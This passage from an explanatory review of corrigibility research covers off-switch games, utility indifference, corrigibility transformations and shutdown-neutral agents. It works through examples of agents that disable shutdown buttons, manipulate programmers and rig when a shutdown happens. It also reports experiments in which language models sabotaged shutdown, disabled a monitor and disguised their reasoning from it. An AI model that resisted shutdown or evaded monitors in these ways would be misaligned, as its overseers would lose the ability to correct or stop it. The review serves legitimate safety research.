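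Neth also argues that an agent may not value learning. This can be true of the agents already described, which are averse to risk or don't assign exact probabilities, but also of agents that doubt they will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real machine can only approximate it, and an advanced one would probably realise this. Neth shows that any doubt of this kind makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. In the +1 or −1 example, suppose the human always answers truthfully and the robot makes the final decision itself. If the robot expects to draw the opposite conclusion from her answer more than 40% of the time, it should avoid hearing the answer.

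One reply is that a robot is right to overrule a mistaken human. *The Veto Variable* cites a supporting result by Milli and colleagues, which shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers can do better for them than one that follows their instructions literally. Neth accepts that Rob's decision makes sense if its initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify the right utility function, and now they must specify the right prior (the robot's starting probabilities), which may be just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves the effect of the prior for future work.

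Another reply is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that people often give misleading signals about what they want, and that a single failure could be irreversible. In Neth's example, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would accept this, it will carry out the plan without asking.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

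The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may avoid its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a program that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

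| Her computer runs | Utility of running legacy code | Utility of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The overall average is 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. When the robot waits, she then knows that the code is modern, so she can let it run on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75.

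If one of them knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make every decision. We might therefore expect the robot to defer more if the human learns more, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose there are now three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her computer runs | Utility of running type A | Utility of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
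| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always wait. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the robot should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, and she stops it only on version 1.0. The average rises to 4/3, but the robot now acts without asking her half the time.

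Better communication doesn't always help either. If the robot can tell her everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. But Garber and colleagues show that letting it send slightly longer messages can make it defer less if they still can't convey everything.

Garber and colleagues worry about this even though the robot bypasses the human only when doing so raises her expected utility. Their reason is that the utility function in the model may not capture everything she cares about, so the plan that scores highest by it may not be the one she would want. They acknowledge that they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

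### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot that waits because it is uncertain has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time, and let p be the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1, and waiting is worth p − 0.1:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
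| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.09 |

Once the robot has learned everything it can from people about its goal, it no longer needs to defer to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes this argument as the institute's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley organisation that favours the uncertainty approach.

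The problem can begin long before the robot has finished learning. Suppose it still gives the action a probability of 0.6 but could work out U by watching the human make other choices. If it leaves the decision to her now, its expected utility is 0.5. If it disables the switch, watches her until it knows U, and then decides, its expected utility is 0.6. The robot therefore disables the switch in order to learn what she prefers. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation, since the robot in its model learns only from the human's use of the switch.

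Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that there is nothing wrong with this robot. If the correct utility function is among its candidates and it interprets the evidence properly, it will eventually know what people want, and switching it off would then make them worse off. Supporters can also argue that the robot is far from knowing this. Until it does, its uncertainty gives designers time to improve their account of how people's behaviour reveals their goals.

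The first reply assumes that the designers have specified the candidates and the rule of evidence correctly, but people want an off switch largely in case the designers got something wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that believes it is optimising human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only which colour that is. This AI would welcome being told that people prefer blue, but if every candidate it considers values paperclips, no amount of protest will persuade it to stop making them.

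### Errors in what the robot takes for granted

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can have this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework that the off-switch game comes from.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, though, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

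The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and willing to learn it from the human. But it prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing she tells it changes its decision. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces expected utility by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so expected utility is negative whatever she orders.

Giving the human a shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty robot can choose whether to obey it, because the robot prefers to continue. Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to obey the button. The human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the average becomes negative again.

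Designers could check for such errors by testing how well the robot predicts people. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey orders for a trial period, then act for itself only if its model would have predicted most of those orders. Carey describes a hypothetical robot that passes this test even though it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees people choose that action every time, so its predictions seem perfect. After the trial period, it repeatedly performs the bad version.

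A more ambitious remedy is to give the robot so many candidates that the correct one must be among them. Carey objects that reasoning about every possible world and utility function is intractable. There has been some progress since then, such as Assistance Zero, a system mentioned in *The Oversight Game* (2025) that could help users effectively in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Even a list that long may leave out what people want in situations its designers never considered.

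Even a complete list doesn't help if the robot misinterprets the evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies learners that infer a person's goal by assuming that she chooses the best action for it. If that action is also among the best for another goal, the learner can't be certain which goal she has, however rational she is. Suppose she picks the only best action for her true goal, and it is one of two actions tied for best under a wrong goal. A learner that starts at even odds will then be only two-thirds sure of the true goal. If it can choose between an action worth 3 only under the wrong goal and one worth 1 only under the true goal, the first will still have the higher expected value, at 1 against 0.67.

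### A learner that trusts the wrong adviser

A world-conditional agent will learn by its rule, but it also protects the rule, including any faults in it. Another variation on cake or death shows how this affects people who try to correct the rule.

The designers want the correct candidate to be the one the programmer names, but they mistakenly write a rule that makes it the one an outside contractor names. The programmer and the contractor will both answer before the agent acts. The agent thinks each is equally likely to say "cake" or "death" and that their answers are independent. As before, it can bake one cake or cause three deaths.

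The designers notice the mistake and offer to replace the rule. If the agent accepts, it will obey the programmer instead of the contractor. There are four equally likely combinations of answers:

| Contractor says | Programmer says | Score by the present rule if the agent keeps it | Score by the present rule if the agent accepts the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | 1 | 1 |
| Cake | Death | 1 | 0 |
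| Death | Cake | 3 | 0 |
| Death | Death | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 2 | 1 |

The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 1 in expected utility to prevent the correction. The intended rule reverses the averages, giving 1 if the agent keeps the mistaken rule and 2 if it accepts the correction.

Unlike a present-mixture agent, this agent still wants to learn about its goal from the contractor. It resists the programmer because, under its rule, the programmer's answer isn't evidence about the goal.

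If the advisers agree more often than they would by chance, the correction looks less harmful to the agent. Let r be the probability that they give the same answer, with each adviser still equally likely to say "cake" or "death". Accepting the correction is worth 2r by the present rule, so the agent loses 2(1 − r). If the two always agree, the agent has no reason to resist, but then the correction changes nothing.

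The designers might make the agent uncertain about the rule as well. Suppose it assigns probability s to the programmer being the right adviser, and it must choose one adviser to obey before hearing either answer. Obeying the programmer is worth 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s, and obeying the contractor is worth 2 − s. The agent accepts the correction if s is above 0.5. This works if the designers have given it a good way to learn who the right adviser is. But that method is another rule of evidence, and if it is wrong, the agent has the same reason to protect it.

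Alternatively, the rule could be that the correct candidate is whichever one the designers finally settle on. The agent would then accept the switch from the contractor to the programmer. But this rule is riggable, because the agent can influence what the designers settle on.

### Giving shutdown priority over the goal

Some proposals don't rely on uncertainty to make an agent accept correction. Carey suggests a small program that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the agent does. People could check such a program thoroughly, and ideally it would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The agent would also need some reason to keep the program, since hard-coded obedience fails if the agent can avoid the shutdown button. The contractor's pupil could then keep trusting the wrong adviser about its goal, as long as it still stopped when the programmer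 told it to.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying. A single ordinary number can't represent this priority, because a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any finite penalty. Their agent therefore compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. If the human tells it to stay on, it should prefer staying on, so that it has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

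Writing down a priority doesn't ensure that a trained system will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimenters gave the models several tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could continue. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence. The experiment doesn't test the off-switch argument, because these models weren't built to be uncertain about a human's utility function in the way the argument requires.

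*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty about preferences. It gives an agent separate values, including obeying commands, keeping the off switch accessible and communicating truthfully, and proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single-step version of the partially observable game. But it also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent that always obeys its off switch may still do harm if the person holding the switch doesn't notice in time, and another may help people while ignoring every order to stop.

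## Making an agent indifferent to a change of goals

A robot that accepts correction because it is uncertain of its goal may stop accepting it once it is sure. Another approach, which works whether or not the agent is certain, is to ensure that a shutdown or a new goal never affects its expected utility. The agent then has no reason to resist or cause either one.

### Five conditions for a shutdown button

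Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and builds only new agents that are corrigible too. They then study one small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

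1. shuts down if someone presses the button
2. has no incentive to prevent the pressing
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it
4. builds helpers and successors that also obey the button
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

An agent that only maximises U_N has a motive to resist shutdown, because it can nearly always score more if it keeps running. Penalties for resistance don't remove this motive. For example, an agent that loses utility for deceiving its programmers may still gain if they believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that their definition of deception doesn't cover.

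A more promising combination scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this goes wrong if shutting down is worth too little or too much. To illustrate with added numbers, suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. An agent that leaves them alone expects 5 + 0.5c. It can also lower the value of normal operation to 9 by spending effort on influencing them:

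- Talking them out of it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. This is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which beats leaving them alone if c is below 7.75.
- Provoking them raises the chance to 90%. This is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which beats leaving them alone if c is above 10.25.

If c is 10, the agent neither prevents nor causes a shutdown. But if it later finds a way of working worth 20, a shutdown worth 10 becomes a loss, so the agent has a reason to prevent one. If its prospects get worse, it has a reason to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers press the button.

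### Cancelling the gain and the loss

An indifference method adjusts the compensation as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong proposed changing an AI's utility function, first to make it indifferent to shutdown and later to make it indifferent to any change of goals. People had earlier suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button, but he thought it unwise to give a very capable system false beliefs.

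Suppose an agent maximises u, and a signal will tell it to maximise v from then on. The signal passes through a device that lets it through almost every time but has a tiny random chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the case where it gets through and u→u for the case where the device blocks it. Before the signal, the agent's utility function is u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier switches. When the signal gets through, the function becomes

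U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to score by its new goal. The third adds what it would have expected by its old goal if the signal had failed. We can now compare the two cases from the agent's point of view before the signal:

1. If the switch happens, the agent will score v, which averages E(v | u→v).
2. The second term subtracts exactly this average, so the new goal adds nothing in expectation.
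3. That leaves E(u | u→u) + C.
4. If the switch doesn't happen, the agent keeps u + C, which also averages E(u | u→u) + C.

The difference is zero, so the agent won't give up any u to cause or block the switch. It also doesn't care which new goal the signal specifies, because the subtraction fully cancels both easy and hard goals. The sophisticated cake-or-death problem therefore doesn't arise.

Once the switch has happened, both expectations are fixed numbers that no later action can change, so the agent maximises v. Armstrong's Theorem 4.1 states that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the transition and a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition. The utility the agent can produce must be bounded, or the expectations might be infinite. The argument also assumes that a blocked signal is equivalent to no signal, which Armstrong notes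 may be false when others react to the agent's goals.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the method with a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, then serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot loses 1 when a human check finds a wristband decision wrong, but checks catch only 1% of its mistakes. It gains 1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough yields about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everyone yields 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. If its goal instead switches from accurate wristbands to serving drinks when it moves to the bar, with a correction that cancels the expected reward from drinks, it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

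### The price of indifference

The cancellation also removes any reason to prepare for the new goal. Suppose a bakery robot's goal u is the number of cakes it bakes today, and at noon its manager will switch it to v, the number of loaves. Only the loaves need yeast. That morning, the robot could throw out the yeast, which would save a few seconds and let it bake another hundredth of a cake.

| | Keeps the yeast | Throws out the yeast |
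|---|---|---|
| Expected loaves after the switch | 500 | 0 |
| Subtracted for the expected loaves | −500 | 0 |
| Added for the cakes it would have baked without the switch | 100 | 100.01 |
| Total | 100 | 100.01 |

The robot throws out the yeast, and would do so for any gain in cakes, however small, no matter how many loaves were lost. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny amount of present value. He considers this a feature of the design because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

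Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new goal, mainly because the correction otherwise isn't stable: the agent would lose no expected reward by deleting it from its own program. If the bakery robot subtracts only 99.9% of the expected loaves, keeping the yeast is worth 100 + 0.5 = 100.5, so it keeps the yeast. However, the switch is now worth half a cake to the robot, so it would give up almost that much to bring about a switch that its manager hadn't planned.

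Indifference also removes the agent's interest in learning. In the original cake-or-death example, we can take u to be the even mixture of the two candidates. Without an answer, the agent causes three deaths, which is worth 1.5 under u. It scores 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 if it hears "cake" and 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5 if it hears "death". So, unlike the present-mixture and world-conditional agents, the indifferent agent won't give up anything to get or avoid the answer, though it obeys any answer it hears. Armstrong says designers could add a reward for seeking out values, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

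### Broken buttons and careless successors

An agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to maintain it. Armstrong notes that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button's wiring if it needed raw materials. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a fully successful method as one that also makes the AI want to preserve the switch, even if it could modify itself.

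The same neglect extends to anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. The agent won't do this work even if U_S assigns a very low value to a shutdown that leaves the machines running, because its compensation rises to cancel the loss. Their Theorem 6 shows that the agent always prefers an action that is better by U_N before a shutdown, no matter how small the gain or how much worse the action is by U_S.

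Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between their fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button can't also spend effort preserving its shutdown behaviour. They thought that Armstrong's version avoided this failure, but Armstrong lists it among the problems that a small change to the method might resolve.

Even with a working button, someone has to define "shut down". An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped operating its equipment at once, but it might need to stay active for days if it first had to take the building apart.

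### Managing the news

The correction that Soares and colleagues analyse has no random blocking device. When someone presses the button, it adds

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

where a is the agent's earlier action. The agent therefore scores every action by how well things go, on average, in the cases where nobody presses the button. It can raise this average by arranging for a press whenever things go badly.

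Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's average payoff in unpressed cases is 10, and it builds the arm even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might get the same effect by planning to cause damage after any bad outcome, so that its programmers would shut it down.

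Armstrong's blocking device removes this incentive in the coin example. After tails, the arm sends a shutdown signal, and the compensation is what the agent would have got if chance had blocked that signal. The coin would still show tails, so the compensation is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

The agent still plans as though the signal will fail. Suppose someone offers the bakery robot a bet in which it gains one cake if its switch fails and loses all its cakes if the switch works. The robot takes the bet even if the chance of failure is one in a million, because its compensation counts only the cases where the switch fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and show that it can be useful. Suppose the concert robot's rewards count only for guests whose ID a human will check. The robot doesn't know in advance which guests will be checked, so it acts as if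 all of them will be and gives wristbands only to those it believes are adults.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, puts the compensation into the reward for each action before the agent takes that action. The method was first published in October 2025, and this description follows the August 2026 revision. The method converts an existing goal G into a corrigible goal in three steps.

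First, the designers give the agent a free way to refuse any update sent through approved channels. It then has no reason to give up anything to block those channels, because refusing is cheaper. Second, they change what it maximises. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would eventually earn under G if it took that action and refused all updates, and it receives this prediction as its reward whether or not it actually refuses. Third, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates. The reward for an action a is therefore

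R(a) = Q_G(a, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q_G(a, refusing) if it refuses

where Q_G is the predicted total reward under G. The agent is myopic, which means that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward and gives its own later rewards no weight. It can still plan ahead, because the prediction covers everything that would follow from the action.

In Hudson's main example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on the way to a target. It can go straight there or first press a button that disables the requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 after the detour, half of all crossings trigger a request, and δ is 1:

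| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

The original agent goes directly and refuses. The transformed agent takes the same route but accepts.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if knowing that the goal would survive every approved update wouldn't change the agent's best actions. Theorem 3.1 shows that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. It also shows that performance doesn't fall before the first update request. Other results show that the agent will let people interrupt an action partway through, and that no other corrigible goal does better by the standard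 of G. The agent also can't raise the reward for an action by using that action to rewrite it, because the reward arrives before the action takes effect.

The comparison of performance assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, apart from the chance that the goal survives. This could fail if people treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more. The agent's predictions also have to be accurate. If a separate part of the program makes them and the designers reward it for accuracy, it may steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete to remove this incentive.

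The transformation keeps many of the drawbacks of indifference. A transformed bakery robot would score throwing out the yeast at 100.01 + δ and keeping it at 100 + δ, because both predictions assume that it will go on baking cakes. It would also dismantle its update channel if doing so let it bake slightly more cakes. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of pursuing its goal, and that designers must ensure that disrupting the channel lowers the agent's score at least slightly.

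Hudson goes further than Armstrong on successors. An extended version also lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating incorrigible ones by more than it could gain from them. This meets the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues only if the designers can list the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

### Testing the transformation

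Hudson first tested the method in a small grid like the one in the example. The shutdown tile sent a request 90% of the time. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times, then recorded what it did:

| Type of agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused a request | Disabled the approved channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 75% | 11% |
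| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Transformed | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The agent that couldn't refuse requests usually disabled the channel that delivered them, so hard-coded obedience isn't enough. The transformed agent accepted nearly every request it could have received.

In a second grid, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was. Standard agents did so in about 5%. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well where it was scarce (74%). It also gave agents a reason to cause updates, which led them to pass by ripe fruit in search of supervised fruit.

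The third experiment used prompts instead of training. Hudson gave three language models 64 coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. They also tried to disguise their reasoning in 0.1% of cheating attempts, down from 17%, although nearly all the attempts at disguise had come from one model, Kimi-K2.5. The models cheated about as often as before, as intended, because the method changes how an agent responds to correction without changing its original goal.

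This is weak evidence for the theory. The transformed prompt told the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it, so a model that was only following instructions would produce the same drop. The prompt also left out an earlier instruction to avoid getting caught, which may explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning. Training models on the transformed reward, which Hudson suggests as future work, would be a better test. Using a wider range of situations would also improve the test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data, so it inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks.

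### Having no preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives up a different premise, that an agent must be able to rank every pair of outcomes. He had proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent or cause a shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome of doing so. To remove such preferences, he proposes a condition called POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"), under which the agent can prefer one history to another only if both last equally long.

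Under POST, an agent has no preference between a short life and a long life, no matter how many coins the long life adds. This differs from giving the two lives equal utility, since one extra coin in the long life would then make the agent prefer it. *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent that follows POST wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective to accept shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes their two measures of success. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to have each possible length of life. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length:

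Usefulness = Σₗ P(length l) × (coins expected in a life of length l) / (most coins possible in length l)

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures, but Thorstad objects that an agent can get the maximum score on the second, usefulness, while collecting fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short life and 10 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time and collects every coin it can, its usefulness is 1, the maximum. It averages 5.5 coins, while an agent that always chose the long life by delaying shutdown would get 10. If the long life offered 1,000 coins, the averages would be 500.5 and 1,000. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

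Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes, because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent likewise does its best with whatever length of life it gets, and ignores its power to choose a more productive length. A defender of POST can reply that the agent is meant to ignore this power, since an agent that extends its life to collect more coins has a reason to resist shutdown.

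Hudson also doubts that POST ensures corrigibility. When the agent plans for a long life, it treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, like the bakery robot that plans only for the case where its switch fails.

Whether the lost performance is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such measures, and Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't settle this. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about the interference, at least once someone has asked it to shut down. The request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful. Thorstad makes a similar point about the language-model experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in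 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. After a clear instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though it stayed at 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results come from simple maths tasks with nothing serious at stake, so they are limited evidence for either side.

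### Ranking obedience above the task

An agent with ranked utilities still prefers to finish its task, but ranking drops the assumption that a large enough gain on one value can outweigh a loss on another. Benavoli and colleagues' proposal and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* both rank obedience above the task.

A finite penalty for disobeying can have the same effect if the task's rewards have a limit and the consequences are certain. If the task can never be worth more than 100, a penalty of 1,000 is enough. That penalty is not enough when the consequences are uncertain. The agent will take an action that gains 1 on the task and adds a 0.01% chance of disobeying, because the expected penalty is only 0.1.

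A strict ranking rules this out, but the agent would then give up the whole task to reduce its chance of disobeying by one in a billion. Soares and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that an agent preserving its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked. An indifferent agent would spend nothing on such checks. Designers presumably want something in between, but Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should spend on keeping its shutdown behaviour.

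Designers would also have to define obedience well enough to give it top priority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from the results on corrigibility that regulators shouldn't rely on the agent's motives. It recommends limiting a system's permissions before anyone needs to stop it, and using outside controls that work without the system's cooperation.
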